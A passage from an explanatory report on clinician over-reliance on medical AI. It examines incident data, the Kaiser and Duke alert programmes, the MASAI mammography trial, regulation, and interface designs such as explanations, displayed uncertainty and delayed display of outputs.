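Researchers can't calculate a rate of harm from MAUDE because it doesn't provide the total number of harmful events or the number of times clinicians used the device. Suppose staff at one hospital use an AI tool 100,000 times and report 10 of 20 harmful events, while staff at another use it 5,000 times and report 2 of 20. The first hospital files five times as many reports, although harm per use is 20 times as frequent at the second.

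Recalls are easier to count, but a recall shows that someone found a fault, not how many patients it affected. *From model failure to system harm* cites a 2026 study in which 43 of 903 FDA-authorised AI devices (4.8%) had been recalled. The review also cites a finding that 44.9% of FDA-approved radiology AI devices had received software updates, so reports under one product name may concern several versions.

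The coding of reports is also a problem. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* sorted reports up to August 2024 into 27 main categories of device problem. The software category covers ordinary programs as well as AI, and the coding does not record whether a clinician accepted, adapted or overrode an output.

The free text of a report does not always show whether a doctor relied on a wrong AI output, even when the output itself is recorded. One report in the 2023 analysis concerned software of the kind used in England's heart-scan programme. The software first gave a patient with a recent heart attack reassuring values of 0.83 and 0.92, both above the 0.80 cut-off. A second analysis gave one value below 0.50 and one of 0.74. The patient had an emergency procedure to open an artery, but the report did not record whether the first result had affected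 care.

### Documented and inferred harm

The MAUDE reports document physical injuries involving devices that contain AI, such as radiation delivered to the wrong place, but very few clearly describe a clinician responding badly to an AI output. In one that does, a clinician gave the insulin dose the software recommended but not the carbohydrate that was supposed to go with it, and the patient's blood sugar fell too low. This report is direct evidence that following only part of an AI's advice can harm a patient.

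The 2023 analysis also found evidence of overrides that protected patients. It counted 11 near misses, including cases in which staff noticed that a calculated dose of insulin or radiation was too high and stopped it.

The clearest accounts of over-reliance come from patients. Five people used a home device while having heart attacks, and it reported a normal heart rhythm. The device can detect some rhythm disturbances but not heart attacks. One of the five said he delayed seeking help because of the result, and two did not delay.

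Deaths are harder to interpret. One of the two deaths in the 2023 analysis followed an ultrasound scan that missed a leaking heart valve. The user had chosen settings other than the manufacturer's. The other death was reported in an anonymous complaint about insulin software, which the manufacturer could not confirm. At Penda Health, reviewers could not establish whether the clinician had seen the red alerts for the infant who died.

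None of these sources directly shows that differences between clinicians harm patients. An incident report describes one patient and one response, so it doesn't show how another clinician would have responded to the same output. In the experiments, some clinicians caught AI errors that others missed. Because AI systems also make errors on real patients, it is reasonable to infer that these differences cause harm, but nobody knows how many people are affected.

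A lack of reports is weak evidence of safety. The FDA warned healthcare providers that some of them might not understand the intended use of software that flags possible blockages in the brain's large arteries, and that misuse could lead to misdiagnosis, injury or death. The Australian researchers included this kind of software in their search but found no reports of such events. A doctor who wrongly took the absence of a flag to mean that the arteries were clear might have had no malfunction to report, because the software could have worked as designed.

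## Standardised procedures and training

Standardised procedures try to reduce differences in how staff respond to an AI, without changing the AI. For example, a doctor might assume that the brain's arteries are clear because the AI hasn't flagged the scan. A hospital might prevent this mistake with a written rule requiring a named person to read every scan in full, whether or not the AI flagged it.

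### What a procedure has to settle

A procedure has to specify who receives an alert, how quickly that person must respond, and what happens if nobody does. Such a procedure would have settled who should follow up Mayo's emailed ECG results, although the clinician would still have needed time to phone the patient.

The procedure should also state whether clinicians must record their own opinion before they see the output. Recording it first gives them something to compare with the output and lets the hospital check later whether the AI changed their minds. But it takes time, and it is impossible when an AI alert is the only reason anyone is looking at the patient.

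Staff then need to know the next step, such as examining the patient or repeating a blood test, and who makes the decision when they disagree. On the simulated ward in London, two junior doctors let an unsafe treatment go ahead after a nurse kept arguing for it. A rule that sends such disputes to a senior doctor helps only if one is available at night.

### Kaiser Permanente's remote nurses

Kaiser Permanente, a US health system, runs the Advance Alert Monitor programme at 21 hospitals in Northern California. Every hour, a statistical model estimates the chance that a patient will die on the ward or need an unplanned move to intensive care within the next 12 hours. A risk of 8% or more triggers an alert.

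*What Do We Do After the Pilot Is Done?* (Paulson, Dummett and colleagues, 2020) describes how Kaiser changed its programme when expanding it after a pilot at two hospitals. In the pilot, ward clinicians saw the scores on their own dashboards. Kaiser removed the scores from those dashboards and sent the alerts to a team of nurses who work remotely, day and night. The remote nurse reviews the patient's chart and contacts a rapid response nurse at the hospital, who has no regular patients and so can go to the bedside.

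The rapid response nurse does a structured assessment and contacts the patient's physician. The physician can start a rescue plan, which may include a move to intensive care, ask for urgent palliative care advice, or do both. The remote nurse then follows the chart to check that hospital staff have met the programme's standards. The programme handles about 16,000 alerts a year, or roughly two per hospital per day.

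Escobar, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, studied 19 of the hospitals, which started the programme at different times between August 2016 and January 2019. They calculated scores retrospectively for hospitals that had not yet started, to identify patients who would have triggered an alert. Of the patients who reached the threshold, 15.8% died within 30 days where the programme was running and 20.4% where it was not. After adjustment, the risk of death was 16% lower with the programme (confidence interval 10% to 22%). Mortality among ward patients who never reached the threshold did not change significantly, so the extra attention to patients who triggered alerts does not seem to have harmed the others.

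This comparison avoids the main problem with the TREWS results because it includes every patient who reached the threshold, regardless of how staff responded. It is still weaker than a randomised trial, because Kaiser chose the rollout order for 16 of the hospitals for practical reasons and was also improving its computing, documentation and workflows during the rollout.

The researchers counted patients with incomplete follow-up as alive, which favours the programme because every hospital was using it by the end of the study. But this cannot explain most of the difference. About 1,000 hospital stays a month reached the threshold, so even if the final month's records missed every death, this would explain little more than one of the 4.6 percentage points between the groups.

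It is unclear what staff did differently. Escobar and colleagues found no clinically significant changes in how often staff measured vital signs, which treatments they gave or what patients had decided about resuscitation. They could not rule out that a broad change in the hospitals' culture, rather than the programme itself, had saved lives.

The study also leaves open whether a shared procedure made the hospitals more alike. In the unadjusted figures, mortality fell at all 19 hospitals, from 20% to 15% at the first to start the programme and from 25% to 24% at the ninth. The researchers describe the variation between hospitals as limited, but the ratios they cite, from 0.9 to 1.5, compare each hospital's mortality with the first hospital's and do not show how much the programme helped at each one.

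### Duke's Sepsis Watch

*Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak et al., 2020) describes the procedure for Sepsis Watch, an AI system that Duke University Hospital in North Carolina launched in its emergency department in November 2018. The hospital's earlier automated alerts for deteriorating patients had caused alarm fatigue without improving outcomes. For Sepsis Watch, the hospital chose rapid response nurses to receive the alerts instead of the staff treating the patient.

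The nurse on duty carries a tablet that shows a black card for each patient who already meets the hospital's criteria for sepsis and a red card for each patient at high risk. On an average day, the nurse sees about 14 black cards and seven red ones. The team set the threshold partly to suit the workload, since it had agreed that one nurse could handle up to four high-risk alerts an hour.

For each black or red card, the nurse reviews the chart and phones the senior emergency physician, who decides whether to treat the patient for sepsis, keep watching or rule sepsis out. If the physician decides to treat, the system starts a timer for the tests and treatments due within three and six hours, according to Duke Health. The nurse tracks these and phones the bedside nurse about anything outstanding. The nurse cannot overrule the physician's decision.

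Sandhu and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, interviewed seven of the physicians and eight of the nurses, four of whom had helped to design the programme. Physicians said phone calls got their attention in a way that pop-up alerts did not, but some found every call disruptive. One said ordering blood cultures reliably brought a call from Sepsis Watch an hour later. The model's inputs include tests and treatments that clinicians order when they suspect an infection, so an alert may partly reflect a suspicion the physician already had.

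The procedure specified who should call whom but gave nurses some freedom over when to call. Some waited for more information to appear in the chart, although the model predicted well within the first hour of a patient's arrival. Nurses also grouped several patients into one call and avoided calling around shift changes. A physician busy with a resuscitation could be unreachable for an hour or two. Two patients with the same score could therefore wait very different times before a physician learned of the score, depending on the nurse and the time of day.

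Duke used the interviews to improve the procedure. Nurses no longer had to call about patients whose physicians had clearly ruled out sepsis or already started treatment, which removed some of the calls from which physicians learned nothing new.

There is little evidence that Sepsis Watch improved care. From March to August 2018, before the launch, 50.9% of 1,377 emergency patients with sepsis received antibiotics, a lactate test and blood cultures within three hours. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation, which developed the system, states that Duke has since doubled its compliance with the three-hour national standard. That claim must rest on a different measure, because a rate of 50.9% cannot double. It also has no comparison group, and hospitals had another reason to improve because the US government was preparing to publish their results on this standard.

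Both programmes need staff that many hospitals lack. Kaiser spreads the cost of its remote nurses over 21 hospitals, and Escobar and colleagues doubt that smaller organisations could do the same. Duke staff worked about 8,000 hours to build Sepsis Watch. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tests the model in another health system's emergency departments, but a hospital that adopted the model without the nurses would have only part of what Duke built.

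### A score that sets the number of readers

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. The MASAI trial used an AI risk score to decide whether a second reading was necessary. One radiologist read mammograms with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores. According to Lund University, whose researchers took part in the trial, the AI also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists.

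About 90% of the mammograms in the AI group went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. If 90% are read once and 10% are read twice, the average is 1.1 readings per mammogram instead of 2, a 45% reduction. The reported fall in workload was 44.2%, so sending most mammograms to a single reader accounts for nearly all of it.

The trial randomised 105,915 women between April 2021 and December 2022, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) reports that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI procedure and 5.0 with standard double reading, a ratio of 1.29 (confidence interval 1.09 to 1.51).

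Some cancers found by screening would never have harmed the woman, so finding more is not always a benefit. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, therefore counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds after a clear result. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives the rates as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference was not statistically significant, but the result showed that the AI procedure was no worse by the trial's own standard. Sensitivity was 6.7 percentage points higher with AI, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

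These are the best results for any of the three procedures, and they come from a randomised trial. But the averages could hide worse results for some women. When a woman's cancer gets a low score, only one radiologist reads her mammogram, and that radiologist may be less watchful because of the score, as readers seemed to be in the experiment by Taib and colleagues. The overall rate of interval cancers in MASAI could still fall if the gains among women with high scores were larger than the losses among women with low scores.

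In the Swedish breast screening study ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, a high AI score then sent the mammogram to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had selected it. This keeps the radiologists' judgements independent of the AI's, but it takes more of their time than MASAI's procedure. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pools MASAI with ScreenTrustCAD and a Korean study, but advises against using the pooled result because the three studies addressed different questions.

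### Separating the procedure from the AI

None of the three programmes shows how much of its result came from the procedure. Kaiser and Duke each introduced a model and a new way of working at the same time. In MASAI, randomisation shows that the whole package raised detection, but the package included the allocation rule and the marks on the images. The extra cancers may have been found because of the marks, closer attention to high-scoring mammograms, or both.

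To separate the effects of the AI and the procedure, researchers would need four groups: usual care, the AI alone, the procedure alone, and both together. In the procedure-only group, Kaiser's remote nurses could have reviewed patients chosen by an ordinary warning score.

Escobar and colleagues cite two earlier studies that suggest alerts alone do little. In Bedoya and colleagues' study, frontline nurses largely ignored an automated warning score, and neither deaths nor intensive care admissions changed. In Kollef and colleagues' randomised trial, patients whose alerts reached clinicians left hospital sooner but were no less likely to die. Neither study used Kaiser's model or hospitals, so comparing their results with Kaiser's cannot show how much Kaiser's nurses contributed.

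Researchers can test one part of a procedure while keeping the alert the same. In *Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care* (2024), patients entered the trial once a clinician had acknowledged a sepsis alert and indicated that sepsis was likely. The hospital switched automated follow-up on and off every seven days. The trial's alert used fixed criteria, but researchers could study AI alerts in the same way.

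Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate*, similarly tested the order of assessment, using a language model. Clinicians either saw the AI's opinion before giving their own (AI-first) or assessed the case before seeing it (AI-second). In both workflows, the AI then compared the two assessments and pointed out where they agreed and disagreed. The 2025 preprint of the 70-clinician trial reported average diagnostic scores of 85% for AI-first and 82% for AI-second, compared with 75% for clinicians using their usual resources. The difference between the two workflows was not significant.

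The order may still matter despite that result, because the AI was usually right and overall accuracy mostly reflects those cases. In the accuracy formula from the opening section, *q* is the share of cases the AI gets right, and *a* and *b* are the clinician's chances of being right when the AI is right and when it is wrong. Suppose *q* is 0.9, and assessing the case first raises *b* by 20 percentage points but lowers *a* by five. Overall accuracy would fall by 2.5 points, close to the gap between the two workflows, even though clinicians would be much better at resisting the AI's errors. Researchers would have to report results for right and wrong outputs separately to show whether this happens.

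### Training clinicians to notice wrong outputs

Maw, Pandita and Burden (2026), in *Hospitalists Are Already Using AI*, cite the trial by Everett and colleagues as evidence that training and workflow determine whether AI helps. They contrast it with an earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, in which GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnoses. Clinicians in the Everett trial had targeted training, but they also used a purpose-built system that compared their reasoning with its own, so either the training or the system could explain why they did better.

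In the trial in Pakistan by Qazi and colleagues, wrong AI advice lowered physicians' scores even though all of them had taken a course on evaluating AI. The course may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. A direct test would randomise clinicians to training or no training, then give all of them the same mixture of right and wrong AI outputs.

Researchers would have to measure responses to both kinds of output, because a course that merely makes clinicians suspicious will raise *b* and lower *a*. Training improves overall accuracy only if

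(1 − q) × (gain in b) > q × (loss in a).

If the AI is right 90% of the time, a one-percentage-point drop in clinicians' accuracy on right outputs cancels a nine-point gain on wrong ones. A course that improved error detection by 20 points but lowered accuracy on right outputs by three would do more harm than good, unless the errors it prevented were much more serious than those it caused.

Much hospital training aims instead to get staff to use the system. At Duke, the rapid response nurses trained extensively in person and practised with a test version of Sepsis Watch. Emergency physicians heard about it in meetings and by email. Sandhu and colleagues report that both groups saw the model's overall accuracy and examples of it detecting sepsis hours before clinicians did. Such examples may persuade sceptical staff to take alerts seriously, but they don't give staff practice in recognising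 wrong alerts.

Feedback could have the same bias. Several physicians wanted to hear about sepsis cases that they had missed and Sepsis Watch had caught. A physician who hears only about those cases will trust the model more, whether or not that trust is warranted. She would learn more about when to rely on it if the hospital also told her about false alarms she had acted on and cases the model had missed. Two of the physicians' complaints at Duke were about these kinds of error.

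Training matters most for tools that no procedure covers. Maw and colleagues cite a survey in which two-thirds of hospitalists (physicians specialising in hospital care) used AI in their clinical work. Most used language models, usually ones not connected to the hospital's systems. A hospital cannot decide who sees an output, or when, if a clinician requests it on her own phone.

### Could a shared procedure make everyone wrong together?

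Critics of standardisation argue that clinicians who all respond in the same way will make the same mistakes. Suppose two readers each accept 40% of wrong outputs, and either can prevent the error by rejecting the output. If they act independently, 16% of wrong outputs get past both (0.4 × 0.4). If they accept the same wrong outputs, 40% get past both, and the second reader adds no protection.

Readers' errors partly coincide even without a shared procedure, because some wrong outputs are more convincing than others. Suppose half of the wrong outputs are obvious and each reader accepts 10% of them, while the other half are persuasive and each reader accepts 70%. Each reader still accepts 40% overall, but both accept 25%, even if neither knows what the other has decided. More generally, if each reader accepts a share *p* of wrong outputs and *r* is the correlation between their decisions,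 then

share that both accept = p² + r·p·(1 − p).

| Relation between the two readers' errors | r | Both accept the wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 16% |
| Some outputs more persuasive than others, as above | 0.375 | 25% |
| Always on the same cases | 1 | 40% |

A standardised procedure can make each reader less likely to accept a wrong output, yet make it more likely that both accept the same one. Suppose a shared checklist cuts each reader's acceptance of wrong outputs from 40% to 30%, but raises *r* to 0.8 because both readers now look for the same things. Both would then accept the same wrong output 26% of the time. That is much worse than the 16% for independent readers, but about the same as the 25% in the more realistic case. The objection is therefore sound, but how much it matters depends on how independent the readers were before the checklist.

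Often only one clinician makes the decision, and in those cases the total number of errors does not rise when different clinicians make the same ones. If 40% of clinicians would accept a wrong output, about 40 of every 100 patients whose clinician receives one will be affected, whether the errors are scattered or concentrated on one type of patient. Concentrated errors are more unfair to those patients, although an audit may find them more easily.

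The total does rise if the procedure requires staff to follow the AI. A rule that every patient with a red alert must have antibiotics would remove variation between doctors, but it would also give unnecessary antibiotics to every patient with a false alarm. A rule that someone must examine every patient with a red alert standardises the check and leaves the treatment decision open. Kaiser and Duke both chose the second kind of rule, so their physicians can still conclude that the alert is wrong.

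A check gives more protection when it brings in information that the AI did not have. The remote nurses at Kaiser and the nurses with tablets at Duke start with the electronic record, which is also the source of the model's data. A wrong blood pressure reading in the record may therefore distort both the model's output and the nurse's assessment. The rapid response nurse who goes to the bedside can measure the patient's blood pressure again.

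Checks that begin with an alert also do not help patients who never trigger one. At Kaiser's threshold, the model identifies 49% of the patients who deteriorate, so the other 51% depend on ordinary care. Hospitals therefore need to continue their usual observations.

There is little evidence on whether standardised checking preserves independent judgement. Naye, Ouellet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, reviewed 11 studies and found more consistent improvements in workflow when the task was already structured, as in screening and referral. None of the studies reported how often clinicians agreed with the AI, overrode it or relied on it, and all had at least a high risk of bias. The improvements could therefore mean that clinicians were checking outputs efficiently or accepting them without much thought.

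### Legal and professional duties

Current rules require hospitals to supervise AI and manage its risks, but leave them to work out most of the procedure. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them, stay aware of automation bias and disregard or override an output. Article 26 requires deployers of these systems, such as hospitals, to follow the maker's instructions, monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

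These duties do not yet apply to most medical AI. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law had postponed the high-risk duties. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, including medical devices that need outside certification, and from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists separately, including the triage of emergency patients.

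England has had relevant standards for longer, and they apply to health software in general. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers and DCB0160 to the organisations that deploy the software. The 2018 versions require each to appoint a clinical safety officer, keep a hazard log and write a safety case explaining how it has controlled the hazards. For example, a hospital could list as a hazard that clinicians may rely too much on the software when it leaves a mammogram unmarked, and require a full reading of every image as the control. The manufacturer's safety case is not enough by itself, because DCB0160 covers the hospital's own use of the software.

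In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and academic group, jointly advised hospitals to set up governance for AI, train staff, monitor each tool's performance locally and report safety events confidentially. Their guidance is voluntary, so two accredited hospitals can introduce the same alert with very different procedures, or none.

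## Interface and human-factors design

Human-factors design shapes tools, tasks and workplaces around how people perceive, decide and make mistakes. A written procedure works only if staff remember it and have time to follow it, but designers can build part of it into the software, for example by hiding an AI output until the radiologist has entered her own reading. They can also change the output's format, which can matter a good deal. In the sepsis vignettes, physicians made better decisions when the AI recommended one treatment than when it listed treatments to avoid.

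### Designing around foreseeable mistakes

Human-factors design starts with watching people do the task. A designer working on a sepsis alert would spend time on a ward, including at night, and might notice that doctors often close an alert because they are with another patient. The designer would then list the mistakes people could foreseeably make with the tool, such as closing an alert unread or assuming a patient without an alert is safe.

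Next, the designer changes the tool or the workplace so that each mistake becomes less likely or easier to undo. For example, the Chicago doctors who could not reopen a closed sepsis alert needed a list of recent alerts more than a reminder to be careful. Finally, people like the eventual users try the new version while doing realistic work, and the designer repeats the earlier steps for any mistakes they still make.

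*Development, Implementation, and Assessment of a Computer Decision Support System* (2026) follows this sequence for a rule-based, non-AI tool that helps staff manage patients on the blood thinner warfarin. Before building the tool, the researchers identified gaps in existing practice and agreed with experts on what it should do.

A usability test of an AI tool has to include wrong outputs, because a test in which the AI is always right can show that users can operate the tool but not that they would notice an error. Realistic testing used to be rare. In *Research Trends in Artificial Intelligence Applications in Human Factors Health Care*, Asan and Choudhury (2021) found 48 relevant articles in a decade of human-factors journals and conferences, and more than half relied on surveys or interviews. They concluded that researchers had made little effort to reproduce real working conditions.

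### IEC 62366-1 and DECIDE-AI

Manufacturers follow a formal version of this method in IEC 62366-1, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) usability standard for medical devices. The current text, IEC's *Medical devices* (2020), requires the manufacturer to specify how people will use the device, identify parts of the interface that could lead to mistakes, and describe situations in which a mistake could cause harm. The manufacturer then improves the design through repeated tests (formative evaluation) and runs a final test on selected hazardous situations (summative evaluation). After completing the process, the manufacturer may presume that the device is acceptably safe to use unless evidence, such as monitoring after sale, shows otherwise.

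The process covers correct use and mistakes, but not the control of risks from "abnormal use", such as sabotage or deliberate disregard of safety information. This boundary can be hard to draw for AI alerts. A doctor who closes her fiftieth pop-up of the night by reflex has disregarded a warning, but not really deliberately, and the manufacturer could easily have predicted it.

An earlier edition of the standard, IEC's *Medical devices* (2007), excluded clinical decision-making from its scope. The current edition does not, which is important for AI because a clinician can operate a device correctly and still believe a wrong output. But the standard prescribes a process and doesn't limit how many users may be misled. It also applies to manufacturers, whereas hospitals often choose the alert threshold and the display. Guidance on applying the standard to AI is still being prepared. ISS's *IEC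 TS 62366-3 ED1*, a project page from Serbia's standards institute, lists a committee draft for September 2026.

DECIDE-AI is a checklist for reporting studies in which an AI tool first supports real decisions on a small scale. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022) developed it with 151 experts and published it in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*. Of the checklist's 27 items, 17 are specific to AI. Researchers should report how they recruited and trained users, how the output appeared on screen, how often users agreed with the AI and why they departed from it. They should also report the tool's usability and how users' performance changed with practice.

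Researchers who never measured learning curves can still satisfy the checklist item by saying so and giving a reason. They could also report agreement with the AI as a single average, although Vasey and colleagues want studies to account for differences between users. The group left trust and interpretability out of the checklist because it knew of no generally accepted way to measure either.

*AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* (Leonard-Hawkhead, Higgins and colleagues, 2025) checked 19 studies of AI for glaucoma against the checklist. On average, the studies reported 84.7% of the generic items and 30.3% of the AI-specific ones. None reported its human-factors methods, a usability evaluation or learning curves. Many of the studies were published before the checklist. The reviewers also took patients' informed consent as the sign of a live evaluation, so some studies may not have involved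 clinicians using the AI.

### Explanations

An explanation shows clinicians something about how the AI reached its output, so that they can spot bad reasoning. If an AI diagnoses pneumonia and a heatmap shows that it relied on the patient's shoulder, the clinician should doubt the diagnosis.

Jabbour and colleagues tested this idea in an experiment, published in 2023, with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read vignettes about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were. Two vignettes came without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a systematically biased one. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw explanations in the form of heatmaps on the chest X-ray, according to the University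 of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%.

| Model | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, accuracy was 2.3 points higher with explanations than without, but the confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2. The explanations may have removed more than half of the harm or made it slightly worse. This doesn't prove that explanations don't work, but a hospital could not rely on them for protection. If hospital patients resembled the vignettes, the estimates imply that the AI would do more harm than good once bias affected about one case in five without explanations, or one in three with them.

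A redesign that only makes clinicians readier to accept outputs raises their accuracy when the AI is right (*a* in the opening section's formula) and lowers it when the AI is wrong (*b*). In this experiment, estimated accuracy was slightly higher with explanations for both models, so there is no sign that the heatmaps simply made the AI more persuasive. But these averages don't show how much the effect varied among clinicians. A two-point gain could come from a small improvement in everyone or a large one in the few clinicians who studied the heatmaps.

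Neurosurgeons, a more specialised group, gained just as little from explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their average accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw an explanation. The gain from 87.7% to 88.5% equals one extra correct answer for every five surgeons, and it was not statistically significant. The surgeons always saw the explanation last, so the gain may have come from another look at the scan.

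The same review describes a survey in which 97 clinicians rated heatmap explanations as understandable and trustworthy. Such ratings are a poor guide to safety, because clinicians would give the same ratings to a convincing explanation of a wrong output.

In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024), 121 participants received AI advice with one of three kinds of supporting information: how well the AI performs, which features influenced its answer, or similar examples. The type of information made almost no difference. Average sensitivity was between 60% and 62% in all three groups, compared with 10% when participants used a conventional clinical prediction rule. Participants' sensitivity varied about as much with AI advice as with the rule, with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points in each AI group and 20 with the rule. This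 comparison is imperfect because nearly all participants scored close to zero with the rule, which left little room for them to differ.

Researchers can test whether clinicians use an AI's explanations by showing them faulty ones. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026), researchers shuffled the reasons shown for the AI's insulin dose in ten cases, without telling the physicians. The physicians first chose a dose unaided, then chose again after seeing the AI's dose, and again after seeing the shuffled reasons. If shuffled reasons reassure physicians as much as real ones, the physicians are responding to the presence of an explanation rather than its content. Ten cases are too few for a firm answer, but the method would suit larger trials.

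### Boxes and saved results

In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) tested two simpler changes: drawing a box around the suspicious area, and deleting the AI result instead of keeping it in the patient's file. Radiologists decided whether each of 90 patients, half of whom had lung cancer, needed a CT scan after a chest X-ray.

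The radiologists read the same X-rays four times, at least a month apart, first without AI and then once with each of three supposed AI programs. One of the researchers had actually chosen the AI results, which were identical in all three AI sessions. The results were wrong for 12 patients, missing four cancers and flagging eight people without cancer. The analysis covered five radiologists, because a sixth had doubted the cover story.

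| Session | Missed cancers, when the AI missed them too | Unneeded scans, when the AI gave a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Result kept, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Result deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Result kept, box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Wrong AI results misled the radiologists in every format. Misses fell significantly when the AI used boxes, and false alarms fell significantly when the radiologists believed the result would be deleted. The paper's key points also include a reduction in false alarms with boxes, but that difference was not significant (p = 0.19).

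Five radiologists read the four cancers the AI missed in each session, so the improvement from 33.0% to 20.7% amounts to only two or three of 20 readings. The improvement is also puzzling because the AI drew no box on those cancers, so the four images looked the same in both sessions. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on the other images saved effort, which left more attention for images without one. But the session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists had already seen each X-ray three times, so practice could explain the result equally well.

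Deletion probably has its effect because nobody can later use a deleted result as evidence that a radiologist ignored it. This fits the fear of blame that clinicians described in interviews. But we can't tell whether deletion improved judgement without also knowing whether it made radiologists more likely to reject correct results. On the four cancers that the AI missed, deletion reduced radiologists' misses by 6.3 percentage points, which was not significant. An increase in misses of only 0.6 points on the 41 cancers that the AI detected would cancel that gain.

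If a hospital deletes AI results, it also can't find out later which radiologists followed incorrect ones. The experiment included five radiologists and reported results as averages, so it can't show whether either change narrowed the differences between them.

### Displayed uncertainty

An AI system can display the uncertainty of an output as a probability, a range or a label such as "low confidence". Ideally, clinicians would follow high-confidence outputs and rely on their own judgement for the rest.

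An interface that shows only a probability does not tell the clinician how much evidence supports it. An AI may give a patient a 50% chance of disease because half of the many similar patients in its data had the disease, which is solid information even though the diagnosis remains unclear. It may also give 50% because its data included hardly anyone like her, in which case the figure is close to a guess.

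In the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists evidently gave too much weight to the AI's uncertain probabilities, and displaying probabilities did not make them respond in the same way. The experiment did not compare this format with a plain verdict or a separate warning about unreliable outputs, so either might have worked better.

Telling clinicians an AI's overall accuracy does not solve the problem either. Bernstein and colleagues truthfully told their radiologists that each program had an AUROC above 0.85. That figure may justify some trust, but it cannot help a radiologist decide which results to reject.

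### Withholding unreliable outputs

If clinicians misuse uncertain outputs, the software could simply not show them. Whether that helps depends on the clinician. Let *u* be the share of uncertain outputs that are right, and *c* the clinician's accuracy on those cases without AI. Withholding helps her if

c > u·a + (1 − u)·b.

Clinician A from the opening section nearly always goes along with the AI (a = 0.99, b = 0.30), while clinician B checks it (a = 0.93, b = 0.84). Each is right 85% of the time without AI. Suppose the AI is right in 90% of cases and marks one output in five as uncertain. Of the uncertain outputs, 40% are wrong, compared with 2.5% of the others. If the software shows the uncertain outputs, A is right in 71% of those cases and B in 89%. If it withholds them, both are right in 85%.

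| | Errors per 1,000 cases, every output shown | Errors per 1,000 cases, uncertain outputs withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician A | 79 | 52 |
| Clinician B | 79 | 88 |
| Average | 79 | 70 |

Withholding the uncertain outputs removes the difference between A and B on those cases and lowers the average number of errors. But B makes nine more errors per 1,000 cases, because she loses outputs she was using well. A trial that reported only the average would make this look like a success for everyone. Labeling the uncertain outputs instead would let B keep using them, but A might ignore the labels.

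The example assumes that clinicians do as well on the AI's uncertain cases as on any others, but those cases will often be difficult for clinicians too. If A and B were right only 70% of the time on them without AI, withholding the outputs would help neither clinician.

The software must also detect when its output is likely to be wrong. A systematically biased model may have learned a false rule and can apply it with complete confidence, in which case withholding uncertain outputs would not prevent the error.

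Clinicians may also mistake a withheld output for a normal result. Bernstein and colleagues cite an older experiment with mammography software that failed to mark some cancers. Readers using the software indicated cancer in 21% of those cases, compared with 46% for readers without it. Software that withholds an output should state that the AI has not assessed the patient.

### Hiding the output until the clinician has answered

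With delayed display, the software shows every output, but only after the clinician has recorded her own judgement, so she has to look at the patient or the image with no suggestion in mind. If the tool is a language model, it should also answer before it receives her opinion, so that it cannot copy her.

The delay could harm as well as help, because a clinician who has committed to an answer may defend it. This would protect her from wrong outputs but also make her reject more correct ones. The average scores in the trial by Everett and colleagues cannot separate these effects or show whether the order changed how much clinicians varied.

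Clinicians who form an opinion before seeing the AI's output do not always take that output seriously. The breast radiologists whom Lebovitz and colleagues observed formed their own opinions first and still dismissed most of the AI's marks.

Requiring clinicians to record a first answer before they see the AI output takes time. At 20 seconds per patient, a breast radiologist with 100 patients a day would spend more than half an hour on it. Under that pressure, she may enter "normal" every time to get to the AI result, and the hospital's records would not show what she actually thought. Designers could limit the requirement to decisions where an error would be serious, or to a random sample of cases, which would take less time and keep the records accurate. In an emergency, the software should show the output immediately.

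### Interruptions and alert tiers

Interruptive alerts, such as pop-ups, reduce the difference between clinicians who check their dashboards and those who don't, but they do not help clinicians judge whether an alert is right. Tiered alerts interrupt only for the most serious warnings and show the rest as an icon or a coloured mark.

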